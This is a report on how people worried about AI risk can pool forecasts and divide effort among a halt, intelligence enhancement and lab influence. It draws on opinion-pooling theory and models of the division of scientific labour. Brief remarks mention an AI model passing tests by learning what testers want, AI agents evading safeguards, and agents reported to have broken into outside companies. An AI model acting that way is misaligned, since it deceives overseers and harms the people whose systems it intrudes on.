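Ana and Ben can also combine their numbers, which statisticians call opinion pooling. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the methods then available, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives a more recent account. Ana and Ben can keep their own opinions and use the pooled numbers only when they act for the group. Dietrich and List call this a compromise, to distinguish it from a consensus, which everyone adopts as their own opinion.

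Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The weights *w* add up to one, and a group can give more weight to members it trusts more. With equal weights, Ana's 1 percent and Ben's 20 percent average to 10.5 percent.

The main alternative averages odds ratios. An odds ratio is the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, *p*/(1 − *p*), so Ana's is 1/99 and Ben's is 1/4. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

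pooled odds ratio = √(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.0503

Dividing an odds ratio by one plus itself turns it back into a probability, which here is 0.0503/1.0503, or 4.8 percent. With more people or unequal weights, the group raises each person's odds ratio to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results.

Each rule has a property that the other lacks. The geometric rule is externally Bayesian, which means that a group gets the same result whether it pools before or after learning something new. Suppose a major government proposes a halt, and both members think this is four times as likely in futures where a halt succeeds as in futures where it fails. Each multiplies their odds by four, which raises Ana's probability to 3.9 percent and Ben's to 50. Pooling these geometrically gives 16.7 percent, and so does multiplying the old pooled odds by four. With linear pooling, averaging their new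 probabilities gives 26.9 percent, but updating the old average of 10.5 gives 31.9. Under linear pooling, a chairperson who knew the news in advance could therefore influence the result by choosing when to announce it.

Linear pooling makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, however the group divides up the other possibilities. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast when superintelligence will arrive:

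| | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Ben | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Linear pool | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Geometric pool | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The numbers are invented. The geometric pool takes the geometric mean in each column (16, 32 and 16 percent) and scales the results up so that they add to 100. Ana and Ben both give superintelligence a 32 percent chance of arriving in the 2030s, but the pooled chance is 50 percent. If someone had asked them only whether it would arrive in the 2030s, the same rule would have given 32 percent. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar example. When a commenter proposed rescaling, its author objected that the probability of one event would then depend on which other questions people happened to ask.

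No formula has both properties unless it copies one member's opinion. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, replied that a pooled opinion is nobody's belief, so it need not behave like one person's. That is reasonable if the pool is only a summary, but Ana and Ben want to act on theirs. They can at least avoid the timing problem by recording each member's opinion and pooling again whenever news arrives.

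The rules also treat extreme opinions differently. If Ana changes her answer from 1 percent to one in a million, the linear pool falls only from 10.5 to 10 percent, but the geometric pool falls from 4.8 to 0.05 percent. One very confident sceptic can nearly veto a bet under the geometric rule, while the linear rule gives a lone enthusiast too much influence. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people judging a lottery ticket. Nine give it a one in a hundred million chance of winning, and the tenth says one in ten. Their average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket an excellent buy.

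Commenters on the same post reported that geometric averages and medians do better than linear averages on data from the forecasting site Metaculus. This is the best evidence for the geometric rule, but the forecast that scores best is not always the best guide to a decision. If Ana and Ben hold rival accounts of how governments behave, and one is about right but nobody knows which, the linear average is exactly correct. It also suits choices between bets, because a bet's expected value rises in direct proportion to its probability of success. The linear average is therefore the better default for dividing people among bets. But a group should calculate both averages, and if 4.8 percent and 10.5 percent would lead to different decisions, it should find out why its members disagree before relying on either.

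Both rules average people's probabilities, which is sometimes a mistake. Suppose everyone in a group gives lab influence a 10 percent chance. Then two members, working at different companies, each learn something the other doesn't know, and each moves to 25 percent. Each discovery triples the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3. Together they multiply the odds by nine, from 1/9 to 1, so the group should believe 50 percent, which is higher than either member's figure. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying opinions like this when they rest on separate private information, and geometric pooling when everybody has the same information. Most pessimists have read the same arguments about alignment, so multiplying their opinions would count those arguments many times. But if a company employee has seen unpublished test results, the group would do better to hear that evidence than to average in the employee's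 number.

### Pooling beliefs when values differ

A group that wants to choose a plan needs values as well as probabilities. To get a plan's expected value, a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by how much they value it and adds up the results. If Ana and Ben have the same values *u* but different probabilities, the average of their expected values is

½*p*₁*u* + ½*p*₂*u* = ½(*p*₁ + *p*₂)*u*

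The right-hand side is the expected value for an imaginary person with Ana and Ben's shared values and their linearly pooled probabilities. If Ana and Ben both prefer one plan to another, this person must too, so the group can pool beliefs without overruling a preference that all its members share. Similarly, if they agree about the probabilities and differ only in values, the group can average their values.

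When both differ, averaging each separately gives

½(*p*₁ + *p*₂) × ½(*u*₁ + *u*₂) = ¼(*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + *p*₁*u*₂ + *p*₂*u*₁)

The last two terms join Ana's beliefs to Ben's values and Ben's beliefs to Ana's values, and nobody in the group holds either combination.

Averaging both probabilities and values can make a group reject a plan that all its members want. Suppose a treaty would either end after ten years with aligned superintelligence or become a permanent ban. Ana values the first outcome at +10 and the second at −10, compared with whatever else she could work on, and Ben's values are the reverse. Ana is 90 percent sure that the treaty would end after ten years, and Ben is 90 percent sure that it would be permanent. Each therefore values the treaty at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and wants to campaign for it. But their averaged probabilities are 50 percent for each outcome and their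 averaged values are zero, so the group values the treaty at zero. If the campaign uses resources worth 1, the group rejects it, even though Ana and Ben would each still value it at 7.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that any method that combines beliefs and values separately, not just simple averaging, will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, unless one member's opinions always prevail. Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 without assuming that groups combine the two separately. He showed that if members' beliefs and values vary enough, a group that chooses as one consistent person would and respects unanimous preferences must adopt one member's preferences.

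Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a weaker condition in 2004. It requires the group to respect unanimity only when members agree on the relevant probabilities, since agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs, like Ana's and Ben's about the treaty, may not deserve respect. Under this condition, a group can average beliefs and values separately.

### Whether pessimists want the same thing

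Linear pooling is therefore well justified if pessimists have the same goals as the others involved. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* claims that pessimists and sincere supporters of Plan 2 are all "fighting for the same thing".

Comments under the post make this doubtful. One lists reasons people give for rejecting the pessimists' case, including that an AI that replaced humanity might have moral value as "a pretty interesting successor species", and that a long pause would become unstable or create a bureaucracy that stifles innovation of every kind. Whether a pause would become unstable is a question of belief, which evidence could in principle settle. But how much human extinction would matter if conscious machines took over, and how much freedom to give up for safety, are partly questions of value.

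People divide over delay in the same way. About 60 million people die each year, so about 1.8 billion would die during a thirty-year halt, more than a fifth of everyone now alive. If aligned superintelligence would have saved them all, which is a very generous assumption, someone who cares only about people alive today should want the halt only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 22 percentage points. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations should want it even if it cuts the risk by a fraction of one point. A pessimist who expects catastrophe by default may support the halt on either view, but the two views can lead to different choices between a ten-year halt and one long enough for enhancement to work.

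People also disagree about which futures count as good. If an AI took control of nearly everything but left humanity the solar system, some would be relieved and others would consider almost everything lost. They could agree exactly on how likely this scenario is and still have very different estimates of the chance that lab influence leads to "a good outcome".

Pessimists' goals are probably close enough for them to pool their answers to factual questions, such as whether the United States and China will sign a treaty with inspections by 2035. They should not pool their estimates of the chance of a good outcome until they agree on what counts as good. Ana can test whether she and Ben disagree only about the facts by asking which bet he would choose if he believed her numbers. If he would choose hers, they disagree only about the facts. If he would keep his own choice, averaging their odds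 won't resolve the disagreement.

### Opinions that people have copied

Pooling probabilities can work badly even among people with the same goals if their opinions have a common source. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* notes that people are more connected to others who think like them, and says that "conformity and belief osmosis" have made sincere supporters of Plan 2 reluctant to support a halt. Pessimists also live and work in close-knit groups, so the same influences could affect them.

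Suppose Ana shares an office with eight people who copied her estimate of 1 percent. If the group polls all nine of them and Ben, the linear pool falls from 10.5 to 2.9 percent and the geometric pool from 4.8 to 1.4 percent, even though the eight copied estimates add no new evidence about the odds.

Partial copying does similar damage but is harder to notice. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would mean they always make the same mistake, the average of a hundred opinions is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Adding more people from the same circle would hardly improve the average, so it would be much more useful to add one person who has learned about treaties or chip factories somewhere else.

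The simplest remedy is to have people write down their independent impressions, and where they got them, before they discuss anything. The group can then count the nine people in Ana's office as one or two opinions, though somebody has to decide how much of their agreement comes from copying. Nine people who had checked Ana's argument separately and found no mistake would deserve more weight than nine who had only heard it.

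### Opinions that pay

A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed ten biases that could lead people to Plan 2 for bad reasons. People want wealth, status among the world's most powerful, a feeling of importance and some control over events. They don't want to look weird to their friends, and they get annoyed with critics who try to stop them or seem to miss an important point. They also find it hard to do nothing, distrust abstract arguments that nobody can measure, and assume that things are basically fine. The commenter thought the wish to feel important and in control probably keeps more people in the companies than money does. All ten biases could lead people to overestimate how promising lab influence is and underestimate how realistic a halt is.

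However, finding a bias doesn't show how wrong an estimate is. The same commenter described conversations in which they could see that the other person was biased, but that person insisted that the bias wasn't in the argument they were discussing. The commenter thought both of them were right.

Nobody in that discussion listed similar biases for the other two bets, and no one seems to have measured them, but several are likely. People who run a campaign for a halt need donors to believe it can succeed. ControlAI's estimates of its chance of winning a ban, for instance, come from the people asking for money. Campaigners can also mistake meetings with lawmakers for progress towards a treaty. Opposing powerful companies makes people feel brave and wins them friends among others who do the same. Someone who has spent years on alignment research without success may find it comforting to believe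 that nobody else could have solved it in time.

Human intelligence enhancement appeals to people whose own intelligence has brought them success, who may therefore overrate what more intelligence could do. Some supporters want the technology for their own children whether or not it helps with AI, and companies that sell embryo selection profit from high estimates of its effects. Since the bet cannot produce results for decades, people who are too optimistic about it now are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

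People who use such lists against others should also apply them to themselves. When someone dismisses experts as biased, Lewis asks "How are you better?", and a halt campaigner who discounts every estimate from company staff should have an answer. Subtracting a fixed amount for bias doesn't help much, because nobody knows how much to subtract. It is more practical to ask people about bets they have no stake in, and to give extra weight to estimates that go against the interests of the person making them, such as when a company researcher says a halt is achievable or a campaigner puts the chance of a treaty at 1 percent.

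## Acting on one's own odds or spreading out on purpose

After pooling what they can, the 27 people in the earlier example may still disagree about which bet is best. They have to take jobs anyway, and nobody has the authority to assign them to bets. Each could work on the bet they rate highest. Or they could look at how the group is spread across the bets, and some could take a bet they rate lower because too few people are working on it.

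### The case for backing a favourite

People probably work best on what they believe in. Campaigning for a treaty means years of meetings with uninterested officials, and a campaigner who privately expects to fail may not keep going. Nobody in this debate has measured how much effort people lose when they work on a second choice, so the nearest evidence is general careers advice. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests in its *Doing good together* that having a well-developed skill is itself satisfying, because it makes people feel competent. If so, a gifted negotiator might be happier campaigning for a halt they have doubts about than doing laboratory work they believe in. People can also work hard on a bet they don't think is the best one, as long as they think it is worth doing.

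People also tend to know most about the bet they favour. Someone with ten years in arms control can start briefing officials on inspections next week, but would need years of training to help geneticists. This expertise matters more the sooner a person expects superintelligence, because retraining could take most of the time left. But judging which bet is best requires knowing the others too. And if everyone's estimates contain some error, the people who rate enhancement highest will include a disproportionate number who have overestimated it. A group whose members each work on their favourite therefore tends to staff each bet with people who are too optimistic about it.

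The argument also works only if people disagree enough for every bet to get workers without anyone planning it, which depends on how many people favour each bet.

### Camps of different sizes

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the 27 people sets *a*, their measure of how promising a bet is, at 0.03 for their favourite and 0.01 for each of the other two. If nine people favour each bet and everyone works on their favourite, each bet gets nine people. This is also the best division on the pooled odds, because averaging everyone's odds makes the three bets equally promising. Everyone puts the total chance of success under this division at 11.5 percent. Each camp would prefer the earlier division of 17, 5 and 5, with the 17 on its own bet, but the other camps would put the total chance of success under that division at only 10.1 percent.

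Equal camps are a lucky case. Suppose instead that 21 people favour the halt, three favour enhancement and three favour lab influence:

| People on halt, enhancement, lab influence | Total chance by a halt supporter's odds | Total chance by an enhancement supporter's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 21, 3, 3 | 12.05% | 8.6% |
| 17, 5, 5 | 12.25% | 10.1% |
| 15, 6, 6 | 12.21% | 10.6% |

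Backing favourites gives 21, 3 and 3, which is much better than sending everyone to the halt. But moving four people off the halt, to reach 17, 5 and 5, raises the total by both sides' odds. (A lab-influence supporter's figures are the same as an enhancement supporter's.)

Halt supporters can favour spreading out on their own odds, without compromising or deferring to anyone. With 21 people on the halt, one who leaves for enhancement lowers the halt's chance by 0.14 percentage points and raises enhancement's by 0.22, by that person's own odds. The next three who leave also add more than they take away. A fifth would lower the halt's chance by 0.17 points and add only 0.15 elsewhere, so the moves stop with 17 people on the halt and 5 on each of the other two bets. People who act on their own odds should therefore sometimes work on a bet that isn't their favourite. Much of the apparent conflict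 between following one's own odds and spreading out comes from using the odds to rank the bets instead of to estimate how much one more person would add to each.

Lost enthusiasm could also cancel the benefit of moving. On these numbers, the first halt supporter to move does some good overall if they are at least 60 percent as productive on enhancement as they were on the halt. The fourth has to be about 88 percent as productive, because earlier movers have already taken the best openings. If people work much worse on a second choice, only one or two should move.

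Backing favourites does the most damage when everyone agrees on the second-best bet. Suppose 14 people favour the halt and 13 favour lab influence, and each sets *a* at 0.03 for their own favourite, 0.025 for enhancement and 0.01 for the other camp's favourite. Backing favourites ignores second choices, so nobody works on enhancement, and each camp puts the total chance at a little under 11 percent. Enhancement should get the most people. With 11 people on it and 8 on each of the other two bets, both camps would put the total chance at 15 percent.

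People who consider what they would add can make a different mistake if they all act at once. Suppose all 21 halt supporters realize they would add more elsewhere and resign at the same time. With nobody on the halt and 27 people on the other two bets, the total by a halt supporter's odds falls to 5.3 percent. To avoid this, they would have to leave one at a time or tell each other who was leaving.

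### Single-player thinking and the portfolio approach

Todd uses the term "single-player thinking" for choosing the best action on the assumption that everyone else will carry on as before. He accepts that this is often reasonable, for example when other donors give from emotional attachment and ignore what anyone else does. It fails in a community whose members respond to each other. If a donor leaves a charity's funding gap open, another donor who shares the same aims will probably fill it in time, so a gift that fills the gap adds less than it appears to. The gift still has value, because it frees the other donor to fund something else.

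The same applies to jobs. Suppose Amy takes a safety job at an AI company that Bob, an equally committed applicant, would otherwise have had. Simple counterfactual reasoning credits her only with the difference between her work and his. Todd adds another term:

Amy's impact = value of her work − value that would have happened anyway + value of what Bob does instead

Suppose Amy takes a job that Bob would otherwise have taken. If her work is worth 10, his would have been worth 9, and he goes on to do something else worth 6, then her impact is 7 (10 − 9 + 6), not 1 (10 − 9). To decide whether to take the job, she should compare that 7 with the impact of her other options. The value of what Bob does next is close to zero if he doesn't share her aims and would do nothing useful instead. This matters a lot for lab influence, because the person who misses out on a safety job may take another job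 at the same company making its models more capable.

Todd recommends a portfolio approach instead of single-player thinking. People list the opportunities open to the whole community, work out the ideal division of people among them, and ask what each person can do to move the community towards it. He argues that the ideal division will be spread out because returns diminish, members can share what they learn from unfamiliar work, and visible successes in several areas help the community's reputation. As a rough guess for the whole effective altruism movement, which covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI, he suggests 40 percent in the most effective area and 23 percent in the next one or two. The rest would go to research on priorities, neglected areas and areas with a high probability of success. He warns that these numbers could easily be off by ten points or more. They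 also assume that everyone agrees on the priorities, and he expects a wider spread when people disagree.

But people who disagree about the odds must decide whose odds to use before they can work out "the ideal division". In the group with 21 halt supporters, averaging all 27 people's odds gives 15, 6 and 6 as the best division. A halt supporter's own odds give 17, 5 and 5, so the choice between acting on one's own odds and spreading out on purpose now affects the placement of only two of the 27 people.

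Those last two moves lose less than 0.05 points by a halt supporter's odds and gain 0.5 by an enhancement supporter's. Todd would probably recommend making them. In his example, one person values option A at 10 and option B at 11, while the rest of the community values A at 30 and B at 10. He advises choosing A, partly because the others' opinion is evidence that A is better than this person thinks, and partly because a habit of small concessions makes everyone more willing to help each other.

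His appeal to evidence overlaps with the case for epistemic modesty. A halt supporter who has already moved their odds towards the group's average will want 15, 6 and 6 anyway, and should not give way again for the same reason. The remaining disagreement is over whether people should give way if they have heard everyone else's opinion and still think the average is wrong. Their only reason to do so is goodwill, which is a weaker argument, but it doesn't need to be strong because giving way loses only 0.05 points.

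### Coordinating without a group mind

One worry about a plan for 27 people is that only a group can make it, and that individuals who ask only what difference they can make are bound to miss it. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a similar complaint about effective altruism, which she called "profoundly individualistic". Hilary Greaves, in her talk *Doing good together*, separates two ideas in this complaint. She rejects collectivism, the view that people must sometimes ask what a group can achieve because no individual makes any difference. She supports coordination, which means that individuals talk to each other and make joint plans.

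Her main example is a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens from the farm each time it sells 25. Most shoppers who buy a chicken cause no extra deaths. But a shopper doesn't know whether theirs will be the purchase that triggers an order, so the expected number of deaths is

24/25 × 0 + 1/25 × 25 = 1

This is the same as the shopper asking a farmer to kill one. Greaves applies the reasoning to the 1963 March on Washington. Nobody knew how many marchers it would take to persuade Congress, or how many others would come, so each marcher had a small chance of making a large difference.

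Greaves allows one exception. If every shopper knew that exactly 578 other people were buying chickens, each could be sure that one more purchase would not trigger a change, even though all the purchases together did. She thinks real campaigns are never like this, and a halt campaign isn't, because nobody knows whether a government would take up a ban after fifty lawmakers support it or after five hundred.

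The 27 people come closer to the exception, because the example gives them exact curves. In the earlier case where the halt needed a critical mass, the first person to join added only 0.02 points, even though sending all 27 would have given the halt a 15 percent chance. Suppose the group is split between the other two bets, for a total chance of 5.3 percent, and one member thinks there is a one in ten chance of persuading everybody to switch to the halt together. Trying to persuade them is worth about a tenth of the difference, or nearly one percentage point, far more than that member could add by switching alone. The mistake in single-player thinking is to leave out actions like this, which one person can take and judge by expected value.

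Stephanie Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, objects to a purely individual view for a different reason. She argues that groups can have moral duties, which create duties for their members, and that citizens of powerful democracies may have many weighty duties of this kind. An American might therefore owe some effort to a treaty campaign even if they could do more good elsewhere. Her argument concerns what people owe, so it doesn't undermine Greaves's reasoning about how to estimate what they would achieve.

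### Why competing for a prize can spread people out

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem since at least 1990, when Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists choosing between two theories in 1787. One theory has a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49, until an experiment at noon reverses the numbers. If every chemist works on the more probable theory, they all switch theories when they hear the result. Each has behaved reasonably, but someone planning research for the whole community would have wanted some of them on each theory all along.

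Kitcher then considers two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. A method's chance of success, with *n* people using it, is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the most the method could achieve with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to added workers. Returns diminish, as on the logarithmic curve. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can work.

In an example with invented numbers, 27 chemists choose between a method with a *p* of 30 percent and one with a *p* of 20 percent, and *k* is 0.3 for both. By his formula, they have a 30 percent chance of finding the structure if all of them use the better method. The best division, with 14 on the better method and 13 on the other, raises that chance to 49.1 percent.

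Surprisingly, Kitcher found that selfish chemists can come close to this. Suppose each cares only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. While all 27 are on the better method, each has a 1.1 percent chance of the prize. The first to switch has the weaker method to themselves and a 5.2 percent chance. People keep switching until nobody can gain by it, which with these numbers happens when 17 are on the better method and 10 on the weaker one. The community's chance of success is then 48.8 percent, almost as good as the ideal.

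This breaks down when a method needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's second curve, a method's chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as people join. If nine people are enough to get everything possible out of either method, someone who switches alone to the weaker one has only a 0.7 percent chance of the prize and does better to stay. Two who switch together have a 1.3 percent chance each, so they should switch. Kitcher points out that the head of a laboratory can move several people at once, which lets a large community escape a bad division. The founder of a campaigning organisation can do the same for a neglected bet by recruiting a whole team.

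Kitcher also thinks it useful that some people are stubborn. Joseph Priestley kept defending the theory of phlogiston, a supposed substance that burning releases, after nearly every chemist had given it up, which ensured the theory got every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be right. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. A geologist could have thought drift improbable and still worked on it for the community's sake. Likewise, an alignment pessimist can work on a halt to AI development without self-deception, even while giving it worse odds than another bet.

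Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats any reward system as a way to distribute people among research programmes. He argues that rewarding only the first success is especially efficient when a second would add little benefit to society. If runners-up also earned credit, too many people might stay with programmes likely to repeat a discovery already made. Rewarding whoever is first is less useful, though, if their result is wrong. Felipe Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that Strevens's defence assumes published findings will hold up when others repeat them, an assumption that evidence about the reliability of research puts in doubt.

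### When scientists learn from each other

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but the scientists in Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) have to find out by exploring. Their computer model is a landscape in which each point is a way of doing research and its height is the importance of what that research would discover. Some scientists work alone and ignore what others have found. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Groups made up only of followers did worse than groups of loners, while groups of mavericks did far better than either.

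Later work has weakened the support that Weisberg and Muldoon's model seemed to give for sending people wherever nobody else has gone. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson showed that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. They also identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions and argued that the model had given no reason to divide labour at all. When they generalised the model to more complex landscapes, they found grounds for doubting that scientists on such landscapes gain much by learning from one another. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes in the rules scientists follow can matter a great deal.

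Johanna Thoma objected instead, in *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (2015), that if mavericks always do best, the ideal community consists entirely of mavericks and there is hardly any division of labour. She blamed that result on implausible assumptions and built another landscape, in which explorers find promising areas and others work through them. A mixture of the two does help in her model, with one restriction. Ryan Muldoon's review *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013) attributes many of the benefits in this family of models to differences among the scientists. That supports some variety among people working on AI risk, but the disagreement over landscapes is a good reason not to rely on any simulation for a particular number of mavericks.

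Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) simulates scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods whose success rates nobody knows. Each scientist uses whichever method they currently think is better, shares the results with their contacts, and revises their opinion as results come in. Groups in which everyone heard every result settled on a method sooner than groups with fewer connections, but were more likely to settle on the worse one. When the better method had a run of bad luck, everyone heard about it at once and stopped using that method, so no new results could correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections kept both methods in use for longer. Groups whose members started with very firm opinions also did well, but when a group had both firm opinions and few connections, its members kept their views for too long.

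Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. If a few more people had doubted the 1954 study, doctors might have learned the cause decades sooner.

In their 2017 paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general Zollman's result is by varying the number of scientists, the amount of data each collects and the difference between the methods. Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data and methods of nearly equal quality. Otherwise the advantage shrank or vanished. They therefore warned against advising real scientists to communicate less.

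### Bets that may get only one try

Scientists can usually try a method again, but the world may get only one attempt at building superintelligence. The gain from dividing people in Kitcher's molecule example doesn't depend on repeated attempts, though. It comes from diminishing returns and from the chance that one method works where another fails. The three bets also have diminishing returns wherever crowding sets in early. But they are less able to make up for each other's failures, because an early arrival of superintelligence could defeat all three at once, whereas Kitcher assumes that two methods never succeed together. Spreading out should therefore help pessimists, but less than it helps his chemists.

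The prize that spreads out Kitcher's chemists is harder to reproduce in AI safety. The chemists avoid crowded methods because each has a smaller chance of winning there, and they are paid only if their method works. An AI company's safety researcher earns a salary whether or not anyone solves alignment. If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to award a prize, and if it doesn't, people may never agree on whose work prevented it. Pay and prestige can therefore draw people to a crowded bet as easily as to an empty one. The companies' safety staff already outnumber halt campaigners on every published count. Without an incentive to avoid crowded bets, people choosing jobs have to check how many others work on each bet and deliberately correct for the crowding.

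Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. A chemist can check a proposed structure against the evidence, but a government can sign a treaty and break it in secret, and a model can behave well in tests because it has learned what the testers want. If people mistake such a treaty or test result for success, they may stop work on the other bets too early, which is the same weakness Romero finds in rewards for being first. Some people should therefore keep working on the other bets until someone has tested the announced success.

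When the choice is between theories, Kitcher's argument depends even more on a later verdict. Suppose one theory has a 0.6 probability of being true and its rival 0.4. Putting everyone on the likelier theory is worth 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, or 0.2 on average. Dividing people is worth 0.8 if the true theory overcomes its problems and wins, and nothing otherwise. If the true theory has a 50 percent chance of doing so, dividing people is worth 0.4 on average, twice as much. But this assumes the community still has time to adopt the winner. A pessimist who expects superintelligence in three years may never see a verdict, or may see it too late for anyone to change jobs.

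For the same reason, Zollman's model supports spreading out less than it first seems to. The bets resemble the hard problems in which Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that limited communication helps, since few people work on them and informative results are scarce. A failed summit could persuade a close-knit community to abandon the halt on very little evidence, much as one study turned doctors away from the bacterial hypothesis. But less connected groups also take longer to agree, and their advantage depends on results continuing to arrive. A treaty that no government has yet proposed produces no results, though steps towards a bet do. Campaigners learn which arguments persuade lawmakers, and company staff learn which safeguards an AI agent can evade.

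Having little time strengthens one reason for working on several bets at once, which is that some need to start before the outcome of others is known. A group with plenty of time could put everyone on the halt and turn to something else if it failed. Enhancement takes decades, so a group that waits to see whether a halt succeeds will have made no progress on enhancement when the halt begins. Influence inside labs is also hard to build late, because a company about to train a dangerous system is unlikely to hire people who might object.

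## Finding where one bet lowers the odds of another

Work on one bet can lower another bet's chance of success, which this report calls undercutting. Joining the wrong bet can therefore do harm, whereas in the sections so far it could at worst waste effort. For example, if safety staff at an AI company make its models look trustworthy, ministers may see less need for a halt. The total chance of a good outcome can then fall, even though the lab influence bet has become more likely to succeed. If undercutting is severe, a group may do better to leave a bet unstaffed than to put somebody on all three.

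### A table of effects

Each of three bets can affect the other two, so a group has only six possible effects to check. For each one, the group asks how work on the first bet would raise or lower the second's chance of success, and what evidence supports the answer. Entries marked "argument" in the table below are supported only by reasoning.

| Work on | Effect on the halt | Effect on enhancement | Effect on lab influence |
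|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | (its own marginal value) | Helps: gives children time to grow up (argument) | Harms: sets company staff against campaigners (argument). Helps: gives safety researchers time (argument) |
| Enhancement | Harms: controversy spreads to allies (argument). Helps: offers a way to end the halt (argument) | (its own marginal value) | Harms: more gifted people build AI (argument). Helps: more gifted people work on safety (argument) |
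| Lab influence | Harms: AI looks safe enough to release (argument, partly supported by one company's conduct); insiders fall silent (personal accounts). Helps: insiders reveal dangers (some cases) | Helps or harms, depending on whether it delays superintelligence or hastens it (argument) | (its own marginal value) |

The argument that a halt would help enhancement is the most secure of these, because it assumes little more than that children take two decades to grow up. *New cause area* (2026), an appeal for more work on enhancement, accepts that a pause is "the top priority" but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". If that is right, enhancement also helps the halt a little, because campaigners can say how the halt might end.

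### Insiders who fall silent

A critic who takes a job at an AI company may say less in public. Joe Carlsmith discussed this risk in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025. He had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and was leaving to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He agreed in advance that Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he can write freely about anything else in AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected some friction from informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time. He said that if he ended up unable to write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

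Carlsmith also worried that working among Anthropic's staff would change his opinions, and that outsiders would take his move as an endorsement of the company. He was much more worried about misalignment than the typical person there, and thought he might well push harder for regulation. He conceded that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent and that he was adding to the problem.

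When an insider holds company shares, it is even harder for outsiders to judge what the insider tells them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter noted that a warning can be more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest, but thought it better for anyone addressing the public to have no such interest.

Carlsmith was describing his intentions before he started the job, and a well-known writer can probably get better terms than a junior engineer. The anonymous employee who was afraid to sign the superintelligence statement is evidence of actual silence, though only from one person. Employees did sign the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, but it asked for much less than a halt and OpenAI backed its aim, so signing probably took less courage. Insiders seem free to ask for what their employers can accept, which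 is of limited use to a campaign to make those employers stop.

Some insiders at AI companies do help the campaign for a halt. Carlsmith argues that companies are well placed to set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation. For instance, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into outside companies, campaigners gained a concrete case of what they had been warning about.

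Campaigners can harm lab influence in turn. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* warned that making people choose between Tegmark's two camps could drive sincere safety staff towards colleagues who rationalise racing. Managers might then stop listening to anyone who sounds like a campaigner. The July letter, which came nine months after the statement on superintelligence, is some evidence that the divide was not yet that deep. But if campaigners won a halt, safety researchers would have more time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, which Carlsmith thinks is the aim of many proposals for restraint.

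### Enhancement and its allies

The call to prohibit superintelligence has the support of faith leaders and Steve Bannon, and some of these supporters may object to engineering children as strongly as they object to building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares favour both a halt and enhancing human intelligence. An opponent could therefore present the halt as part of a plan to breed geniuses, and some of its religious supporters might leave.

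Campaigners for a halt will also lose a precedent if enhancement's supporters end the restraint on engineering embryos. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses germline engineering, alongside nuclear and chemical weapons, as a lesson in how far people can restrain a technology.

Benson-Tilsen, who promotes human intelligence amplification (HIA), had always assumed that more human brainpower is good. Then several people asked him whether some of the extra geniuses would build dangerous AI. He gave his reasons for optimism in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025; "X-risk" means existential risk). In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he listed every opposing reason he could think of, including some he does not believe.

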